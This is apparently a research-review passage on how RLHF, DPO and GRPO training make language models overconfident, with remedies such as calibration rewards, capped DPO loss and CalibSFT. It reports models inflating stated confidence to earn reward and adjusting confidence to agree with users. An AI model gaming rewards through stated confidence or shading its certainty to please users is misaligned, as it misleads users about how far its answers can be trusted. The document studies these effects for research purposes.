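Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for phrases of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones.

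These differences are small, but a reward model trained on the datasets penalised hedging heavily. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The test answers stopped before naming a city, so the scores reflect only the wording.

Readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the start of an answer to a hard trivia question. The participants relied on plain and emphatic openings about 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. A model that merely stops hedging will therefore look certain, even when it is wrong. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more phrases expressing doubt than certainty, and models trained with RLHF did the opposite.

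Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from a benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When the two answers were identical except for the score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, whether the answer was the better or the worse one of its original pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often.

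A language model trained against such a reward can score better by stating more confidence without changing its answers. As expected, Leng and colleagues found that models trained with DPO or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for RLHF, mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale on a test of common sense. The same models used a wider range of the scale before preference training. Across six datasets, PPO generally raised accuracy but raised ECE and lowered AUROC.

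One remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On grade-school mathematics, this left Llama 3 8B with an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than ordinary PPO. Another remedy keeps the reward model but changes the reward:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, "average" is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer 1 point below average loses 0.8. Both remedies lowered ECE, but the second uses an adjustment that is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 100% whenever it expects to score above average and 0% otherwise. A model that is 70% sure has no incentive to say so. Both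 remedies also use the reward model's preferences as a stand-in for the truth.

*Forward versus Backward* (2026), a more recent experiment, suggests that the problem has persisted. A model was asked to check its own solutions, and before preference training it flagged 67.8% of its errors. After DPO, two versions of the model were more accurate but flagged only 44.7% and 46.3% of their errors. One suggested explanation is that the training pairs marked the chosen responses as correct, which may have taught the model to treat its own output as correct more generally. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to a related effect, in which RLHF leads a model to adjust its confidence to agree with the user.

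### Confident errors before and after post-training

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of token probabilities, testing five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues told the models to give only the name of the answer, which left no room for hedging. A confident error again meant a wrong answer whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95.

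| Base → instruction-tuned | Confident errors | Share of errors that were confident | Confident answers that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 0.9% → 10.5% | 96% → 75% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 0.4% → 12.8% | 97% → 74% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 0.4% → 4.9% | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 0.6% → 4.8% | 97% → 89% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
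| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 1.0% → 16.5% | 96% → 77% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

Confident errors increased 10 to 35 times after post-training, more than the rise in total errors can explain. Mistral 7B made 10,622 errors before post-training and 12,971 after. If the share of errors that were confident had stayed at 0.9%, about 118 of the later errors would have been confident, instead of 1,366.

The models also gave more right answers with high confidence, but not enough to keep the high scores reliable. Base models' answers with confidence scores of 0.95 or above were right about as often as those scores imply. For three of the five instruction-tuned models, about one in four such answers was wrong. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as factual mistakes, so faulty marking isn't the cause.

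For 68.4% of these errors, all ten further answers that Huang and colleagues sampled repeated the same false name. This undermines methods that look for disagreement between samples, such as semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. Its AUROC was 0.78 for base models but 0.51, little better than chance, for instruction-tuned ones.

The study doesn't specify which answers these two figures cover. If the second covers only answers with a probability above 0.95, the comparison exaggerates the decline, because a model will usually repeat an answer that probable. In a separate test limited to those answers, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. The entropy of the final token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, so the probabilities still carried some information that couldn't be obtained from repeated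 sampling.

Lowering the confidence of these answers would warn the user but would rarely supply the right answer. Huang and colleagues found that when Mistral made a confident error, the correct answer's first token had a median rank of 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA. They also tried five remedies that don't change the model's weights, including asking it to reconsider and taking a vote among samples. None removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

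### How much is due to the chat format

Base models received two worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned models received the question in their usual chat format. Instruction-tuned models are known to be more confident in an answer presented as their own turn in a conversation, so the format could have affected the results. Huang and colleagues therefore retested three instruction-tuned models with a bare question and no chat markers.

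| Confident errors | Base model | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. The change in the weights therefore seems to matter, but Huang and colleagues go too far in attributing most of the effect to it, since 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and only 15% for Llama. The control is also imperfect, because the bare question left out the two worked examples. A better test would give both versions of each model the same text.

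The counts also vary between the study's tables. Base Llama 3.1 8B had 38 confident errors in the main comparison, 63 in another test and 23 in a breakdown by dataset, each out of the same number of questions. The tuned Qwen3 8B had 1,768 in one table and 924 in another.

The most serious conflict is between the study's accuracy figures. In the main comparison, Mistral's accuracy fell from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, but in the breakdown it rose from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The study therefore can't establish whether post-training made Mistral hallucinate more. The finding about confidence holds either way, because even in the breakdown, where Mistral's errors fell from 14,305 to 11,662, its confident errors rose from 63 to 1,630.

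### Which stage of training does it

Comparing a base model with a finished one shows only the combined effect of every training stage in between. Huang and colleagues separated the effects of each stage using Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

| Tülu 3 | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
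| Confident answers that were right | 96% | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Logit margin on the first token | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.78 | 2.02 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 195 confident errors, the largest relative increase at about fourfold. DPO then added 363, more than doubling the total, and RLVR raised it further. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so differences in length don't explain the trend. But each stage also used different data, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the training methods.

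A second series, built on Mistral 7B, appears to show a larger effect, but differences in answer length make the counts hard to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The base model's answers averaged about 3 tokens, the SFT model's 10 to 13, and the DPO model's 29 to 41.

A geometric mean weights every token equally, although only a few may state the fact. If a model is certain of every other token, a 30-token answer can have a mean of 0.95 even when the token that decides the fact has a probability of 0.21, because 0.95³⁰ is about 0.21. Ordinary variation in wording lowers the mean. At a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.95, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

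Huang and colleagues also measured the margin on the first token, which doesn't depend on length. In the Mistral series, it rose from 1.5 after SFT to 3.8 after DPO. The first-token margin is useful when the answer is a bare name, but in a full sentence the first token may be "The", and a large margin then reflects certainty about how to begin the sentence. The Tülu results are therefore better evidence about facts.

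### Why DPO keeps widening the gap

DPO starts with a frozen copy of the model, called the reference. For each pair of answers, it measures how much training has favoured the preferred answer w over the rejected answer l:

Δ = ln[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − ln[π(l) / π_ref(l)]

π is the probability the model now gives to the whole answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference. At the start, the two models are the same and Δ is 0. The loss is

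loss = −ln σ(βΔ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The constant β, often 0.1, controls how far the model must move from the reference to reduce the loss. Differentiating with respect to Δ gives

∂loss/∂Δ = −β × σ(−βΔ)

σ is always greater than 0, so the gradient is negative at every finite Δ. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, as with the logit margin under cross-entropy. The table shows how the pressure declines when β is 0.1.

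| βΔ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Gradient on Δ | −0.050 | −0.027 | −0.005 | −0.0007 |
| Growth in the ratio π(w)/π(l) | none | 22,000 times | 10¹³ times | 5 × 10²¹ times |

The huge ratios are less extreme than they look, since they apply to whole answers. If each token of a 100-token answer becomes about 10% more likely and the rejected answer's probability doesn't change, the ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000.

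Huang and colleagues present a theorem about factual errors. It applies to a pair of answers about a fact the reference model hasn't learned, so that both start out about equally unlikely. They prove that no finite gap between the two answers minimises the loss, so the gradient never reaches zero. From this they infer that the model becomes nearly certain of its first token, and that this certainty carries over to questions outside the training data, but the proof doesn't establish either step.

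The gap Δ can widen even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves while the rejected answer's falls by a factor of 100, Δ rises by 3.9. The gradient doesn't depend on whether the preferred answer is true or whether the model knows the fact. Transfer to new questions is plausible because the same weights produce every answer, but it needs experimental evidence.

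The theorem also doesn't explain why DPO should do more harm than supervised fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, the gradient on the logit of an example token has a magnitude of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. In DPO, the gradient on a token of the preferred answer is

β × σ(−βΔ) × (1 − p)

Huang and colleagues call the extra factor an accelerator, but it is never larger than β and shrinks as the gap grows. Modern optimisers rescale gradients, so the constant β matters less than it seems, but the factor still shrinks. A more fundamental difference is that DPO compares two answers and makes the rejected one less likely.

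### Preference collapse

The same loss can turn a mild preference among people into near-certainty in a model. Suppose 70% of judges prefer answer w and 30% prefer l, and the training data contain all their votes. The average loss is then

−0.7 × ln σ(βΔ) − 0.3 × ln σ(−βΔ)

This loss has its minimum at βΔ = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 0.1, Δ is about 8.5. If the reference model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained model now gives w about 4,800 times the probability of the other answer. Between the two, it would choose w 99.98% of the time, though only 70% of judges preferred it. With a single vote per pair, as is common, the loss has no minimum, and training keeps pushing Δ higher.

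Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, describe such results as preference collapse, a term that *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already used. A model's preference has collapsed when

π(w) / [π(w) + π(l)] > share of people who prefer w

One explanation is that preference training teaches a model to concentrate on one answer, and that this tendency spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Even without this tendency, the model could be badly calibrated, because the share of people who like an answer isn't the chance that it is true.

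Xiao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that they describe as trained with DPO or RLHF. The models' ECE on a mixture of exam questions ranged from 14% to 20%. These figures don't represent preference-trained models in general, because they chose models with notably poor calibration and excluded the official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

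They then fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 3,000 questions from the same datasets, training only on the letter of the correct answer.

| | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tülu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 62.1% → 66.1% |
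| Mistral 7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Overconfidence fell sharply while accuracy changed only modestly, which is good evidence that the two can be separated after preference training. Temperature scaling removed 42–60% of the calibration error without changing any answer, so much of the error came from the scale of the probabilities. On a science test outside the training data, temperature scaling worked slightly better than fine-tuning for two of the four models.

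Longer training on the full text of the questions as well as the answers raised accuracy to as high as 85%, but calibration was worse than after the lighter treatment. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a limit beyond which accuracy and perfect calibration conflict. They define this limit as the highest accuracy any perfectly calibrated model of that kind can reach, but they can't calculate it for a real model.

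### Ten epochs of DPO

To see what happens when preference training goes on too long, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for ten epochs on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They started from the Instruct version, which had already been through post-training. They compared standard DPO with a version that limits the gap:

loss = −ln σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = 3.8 × e^(−H / ln V)

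H is the entropy of the reference's first token and V is the vocabulary size. Once a pair's βΔ reaches the cap M, its gradient becomes zero and it stops affecting the model. M is 3.8 when the reference puts all its probability on one first token and about 1.4 when it spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary, so training stops earlier on unfamiliar material.

| | Accuracy | Confident errors | First-token margin | ECE |
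|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, epoch 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 3.61 | 0.282 |
| Standard DPO, epoch 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 4.38 | 0.391 |
| Standard DPO, epoch 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 4.51 | 0.410 |
| Capped loss, epoch 1 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 3.60 | 0.279 |
| Capped loss, epoch 8 | 47.6% | 1,559 | 3.78 | 0.332 |
| Capped loss, epoch 10 | 47.6% | 1,480 | 3.77 | 0.363 |

With standard DPO, accuracy fell by 4.7 points while ECE rose by 12.8. Overtraining seems to have caused both. The loss of accuracy fits a known weakness of DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes how the training loss can keep improving while output quality stalls or falls below that of the original model.

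The capped loss prevented the drop in accuracy but apparently not the growth in overconfidence. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. By that estimate, average confidence rose from about 76% to 84% with or without the cap.

But another table in the study gives different ECE figures after one epoch, 0.377 for standard DPO and 0.362 for the capped loss. The models appear to be the same ones, because the confident-error counts match exactly. The ECE figures in this table are more plausible, because the model's ECE before this training was 0.357, and a fall to 0.282 would mean that the first epoch of DPO had greatly improved calibration. If they are right, the capped model's ECE stayed flat, while standard DPO's rose by only 3.3 points, less than its accuracy fell, and its average confidence hardly changed.

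On that reading, ten epochs of standard DPO made the model wrong more often but left it about as confident as before, which is still one way overtraining can produce both faults. Some probabilities did become more extreme. Confident errors rose from 14% of all errors to 19% at epoch 8, then fell to 17% at epoch 10, while the first-token margin rose throughout.

The run also shows that a short course of DPO may add few confident errors. The model made 1,615 before DPO, and one epoch added only 15. The total was 1,701 with β at 0.05, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,595 at 0.2, so the largest β left slightly fewer than before DPO. This fits the formula, since a larger β lets the gradient fade at a smaller gap. A developer could also get most of the cap's benefit by stopping after one epoch, though ten epochs with the cap produced 9% fewer confident errors than one epoch without it, at the same accuracy.

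Other results fit the proposed mechanism less well. When Huang and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of conversations, the largest margin on the training pairs fell from 37 to 9. Confident errors should also have fallen if wide margins in training caused certainty on new questions, but they rose from 1,630 to 1,718. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth in its first-token margin, and its confident errors were slightly more frequent with the capped loss than with standard DPO.

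### Is preference training to blame?

In an older experiment, most of the damage to calibration came from supervised fine-tuning. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model, on general instructions and then applied RLHF. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) as the model predicted ordinary text, completed factual statements and answered exam questions. Supervised fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, and more epochs usually worsened it further. Three epochs of RLHF then caused no significant further damage. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so the extra calibration error came mainly from changes in confidence.

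Calibration also depended on the training data. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model, harmed calibration more than training on an equal number of examples written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the volunteers' data were more varied. On exam questions, one epoch of the volunteers' data improved calibration, but later epochs reversed the gain.

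The finding about RLHF has a serious confound. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but their most damaging fine-tuning runs changed all the weights. When they used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, calibration barely worsened with more epochs either, often by only about 0.001. LoRA might therefore have prevented harm that RLHF would have caused if it had changed all the weights. In addition, GPT-4 rather than people ranked the responses in the RLHF data.

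In the Tülu series, as in Zhu and colleagues' work, the problem begins with supervised fine-tuning, but in Tülu, DPO clearly adds to it. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*, using the same data for each method and starting each from Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Their training data covered seven tasks and included examples in which the model judged whether its own answers were right. For tasks with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option. For the rest, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its answer.

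| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

These figures give only mixed support to Xie and colleagues' conclusion that DPO makes confidence less reliable. ECE fell by 4.6 points after DPO, and a 3.1-point rise in accuracy could account for about two-thirds of that improvement. AUROC worsened, but almost entirely because of grade-school mathematics, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the other six tasks, it averaged 0.81 both before and after DPO. This is weak evidence of general harm, though DPO clearly improved confidence much less than SFT did.

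SFT worked here but did damage elsewhere because the training data differed. In this experiment, the model trained on judgements of its own answers, some of which were wrong, so log loss rewarded it for giving "Yes" the right probability. General instruction data contain no such judgements, so training pushes the model to reproduce every target answer with as much certainty as possible.

DPO can also make a model less overconfident if the pairs reward accurate confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) took responses that gave a confidence for each factual claim and corrected the figures that didn't match whether the claim was right. It then trained the model to prefer the corrected version, using the same loss that widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers in other DPO training. Both versions made the same claims, so the model could learn the preference only from the stated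 confidence. This training lowered confidence in false claims and raised it in true ones.

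## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Tone can sway the raters in preference training, but it doesn't affect the automatic check used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models trained with RLVR are still usually overconfident, because a reward for correctness alone is never higher when the model expresses less confidence. However, some of the evidence that RLVR worsens calibration is weaker than it looks, and several methods make a model's stated confidence better calibrated with little loss of accuracy.

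### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO scores each answer against the others sampled for the same question. With a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score, called the advantage, is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The score depends on how many answers in the group are right.

| Right answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
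| Score of each right answer | – | +2.65 | +1.73 | +1.00 | +0.38 | 0 |
| Score of each wrong answer | 0 | −0.38 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −2.65 | – |

GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's score. It then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, and limits how much a single update can change their probabilities.

If a question has only one right answer, the expected reward equals the probability the model gives to that answer, so it is highest at 100%. As in the earlier sampling example, always choosing the top option earns the most even when that option is right only 70% of the time, so giving it a probability of 70% never yields a higher expected reward than giving it 100%.

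A model that is already certain of a wrong answer gets almost no correction. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one otherwise, only about 8% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain a right one. In the other groups, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If it gave the wrong answer 70% of the time, 94% of groups would contain a right one.

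If a problem has two valid solutions, a model that gives each of them half the time gets the same reward as one that always gives the same solution. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response, and they acknowledge in the full proof in their appendix that any spread over right responses is optimal. Training may still reduce this spread, because the model samples its more probable solutions more often and so reinforces them more often.

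### What happens to confidence during training

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text attributes both results to AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, but the calibration figures match the averages over five mathematics tests.

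Ordinary ECE on those five tests fell from 0.311 to 0.248 over the same training, while accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. By the study's own formula, the overconfident part can't exceed the total, so an overconfident part of 0.362 and a total of 0.248 can't both be right. The 0.362 may be an average over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, those answers became worse calibrated while calibration as a whole improved. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75, so confidence also became somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

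The study defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but for a 1,000-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average probability of about 0.9999 per token. The reported confidence values are more likely to be per-token averages, which partly reflect certainty about wording.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case of confidence changing without a change in accuracy. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then tested it on six other datasets.

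| Average over six other datasets | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After training for correctness alone | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. It became more overconfident without making more mistakes, and its stated confidence no longer helped to identify its errors. On HotpotQA itself, stated confidence also reached nearly 100%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 only because accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%.

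Confidence can also rise on solutions that stay wrong. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes this pattern in token probabilities and attributes it partly to the score that all tokens in a solution share. A right solution raises the probability of all its tokens, many of which may also appear in wrong solutions. The limit on each update also favours increases in probability over decreases. The penalty that many developers add for moving away from the starting model contributes too, because it mostly restores probabilities that training has lowered. That penalty can't be essential to the rise in confidence, since Ma and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both trained without it.

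### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Methods that add a calibration reward sometimes lose accuracy, and Ma and colleagues offer a proof of why. Consider one question, to which the model gives answer y with probability π(y). Let R(y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ(y) be the confidence that goes with the answer. Then

accuracy = Σ π(y) R(y)

average confidence = Σ π(y) φ(y)

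Training changes both by moving probability between answers. The proof compares the direction that raises accuracy fastest with the direction that raises confidence fastest, using the Fisher metric, which measures changes in the model's output probabilities instead of its raw weights. Their inner product equals the covariance of R and φ. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive, so a step that raises accuracy also raises average confidence. An overconfident model needs its confidence to fall, so the calibration gradient points the other way:

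⟨accuracy gradient, calibration gradient⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ) < 0

Here ℓ is the calibration loss and c is average confidence. The derivative is positive when the model is overconfident.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right, and it has 90% confidence in the right ones and 70% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 80%. Moving 10 points of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises average confidence to 82%. If the confidence of each answer is fixed, the model can lower its average confidence only by giving wrong answers more often.

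But accuracy in this example rises by 10 points and confidence by only 2, so overconfidence shrinks from 30 points to 22. The proof misses this because it differentiates the calibration loss through confidence and leaves out the part that runs through accuracy. If the loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, including that part changes the inner product to

2 × (confidence − accuracy) × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

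This is never negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance can't exceed the variance when confidence lies between 0 and 1. With this loss, the conflict arises only if the training method treats accuracy as a fixed target.

The proof also holds each answer's confidence fixed, so it doesn't cover a model that learns to attach less confidence to the same answers. Temperature scaling does this without changing accuracy. The argument gives a reason to train answers and confidence with separate signals, but it doesn't show that better calibration must reduce accuracy.

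### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the method of Damani and colleagues, has the model state a confidence q after its answer. The reward is

reward = r − (q − r)²

At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right. With a 70% chance, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40.

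Log loss also rewards honest probabilities, but it can't simply replace the squared penalty. A model with a 50% chance of being right that states 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 it would get for giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

In the HotpotQA experiment, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer to vary how much evidence the model had. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone, and reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR's accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.9%, and its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26. On the six datasets outside the HotpotQA training, RLCR's ECE was 0.21, less than half the correctness-only model's 0.46 but still large. Most of the gain came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-only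 model to first analyse its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA ECE only to 0.34.

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), from Ma and colleagues, splits the response in two. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual correctness reward, while the tokens that state the confidence get

confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

The target is the average of the group's accuracy and the answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two of eight answers are right, the target is 0.625 for each right answer and 0.125 for each wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than correctness alone, and including each answer's own correctness teaches the model to distinguish between its answers.

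Across the five mathematics tests, DCPO had an ECE of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model's stated confidence. Its accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. Training on the same kind of targets without separating the two rewards gave lower accuracy (57.3%) and a higher ECE (0.258). On three code-writing tests, DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy, at about 51%, and reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

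The confidence reward is flawed because it uses an absolute difference, which favours the median target over the mean. Suppose six of eight answers are right and the model can't distinguish them from the other two. Six targets are 0.875 and two are 0.375, so the model gets the highest reward by stating 87.5% every time, although only 75% of the answers are right. A squared penalty would favour the mean, 75%.

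DCPO separates the model's stated confidence from its answer. It doesn't necessarily change the answer's token probabilities, because those tokens still get a reward for correctness alone. Ma and colleagues report only stated confidence for DCPO, so their results don't show whether its token probabilities became better calibrated. Stated confidence and token probabilities can differ considerably. In the HotpotQA experiment, the correctness-only model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. Those token probabilities ranked the answers fairly well but were much too high, with an ECE of 0.36.

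### How well the remedies hold up

Two later studies retrained Qwen3-8B with both methods: *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy on mathematics, followed by the ECE of stated confidence. The two studies used different tests and settings, so results are comparable only within a column.

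| | Ma and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 57.4%, 0.372 | 64.2%, 0.315 | 70.6%, 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5%, 0.139 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 68.2%, 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8%, 0.128 | 64.7%, 0.122 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

RLCR loses little or no accuracy in these comparisons. In the first column, GRPO's score drops from 60.4% to 57.4% because the prompt also asks for a confidence level, so much of RLCR's apparent loss in that study comes from comparing models with different prompts.

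DCPO's advantage is also less certain than the original results suggest. In the last column, which averages three training runs, its ECE was no better than GRPO's. Its AUROC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.78, so its stated confidence still better separated right answers from wrong ones.

A model's habits before reinforcement learning limit what either reward can teach. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per training question from three open models, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%. GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. If a model states 40% in one response out of a thousand, that value will appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, however well it would score. The proof makes the same point for any set of confidence values:

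gradient on value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

where πᵢ is the probability of stating that value and uᵢ is its expected reward. A value with a probability near zero gets a gradient near zero. In a run with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve, because the model moved probability among a few familiar values without learning which answers deserved the lower ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

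Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It takes 50 responses to each question and replaces the confidence stated in each with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of the response. It then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learns the target confidence in every example, but learns the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

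| Mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 |

Calibration improved more on general questions outside the training subject, where ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182 for RLCR and from 0.324 to 0.173 for DCPO. Both methods still left a lot of miscalibration on these questions.

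Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens in the vocabulary and reads confidence from the probability of one relative to the other, instead of sampling a number. Because the model computes this value directly, training can adjust it with an exact gradient, even for values the model would rarely have written out. In one mathematics run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094. Its scores also give more control over which answers to accept, with 372 possible cut-off points on the mathematics tests, compared with 22 for DCPO.

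GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed result. Without the division, ECE fell from 0.292 to 0.036, and accuracy was about the same (68% against 67%).

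Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the predictions in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. A prediction of 0.9 gets 0.25 more reward than 0.7 when the event happens and 1.10 less when it doesn't. The loss is rarer but large enough to make 0.7 the better prediction on average. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size, so training favors 0.9, which gets the higher reward in 70% of cases. The bias may be weaker in ordinary question answering, where the same group can contain right and wrong answers.

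### Does supervised fine-tuning calibrate better?

Two studies from 2026 conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improves calibration and that training on rewards doesn't. One is the comparison by Xie and colleagues, in which SFT improved confidence much more than DPO did. GRPO, also tested there, reduced ECE from 0.163 to 0.135, but accuracy rose by 2.4 points, which could account for most of the improvement. AUROC went from 0.806 to 0.809. According to the abstract, GRPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but on these averages reliability was roughly unchanged.

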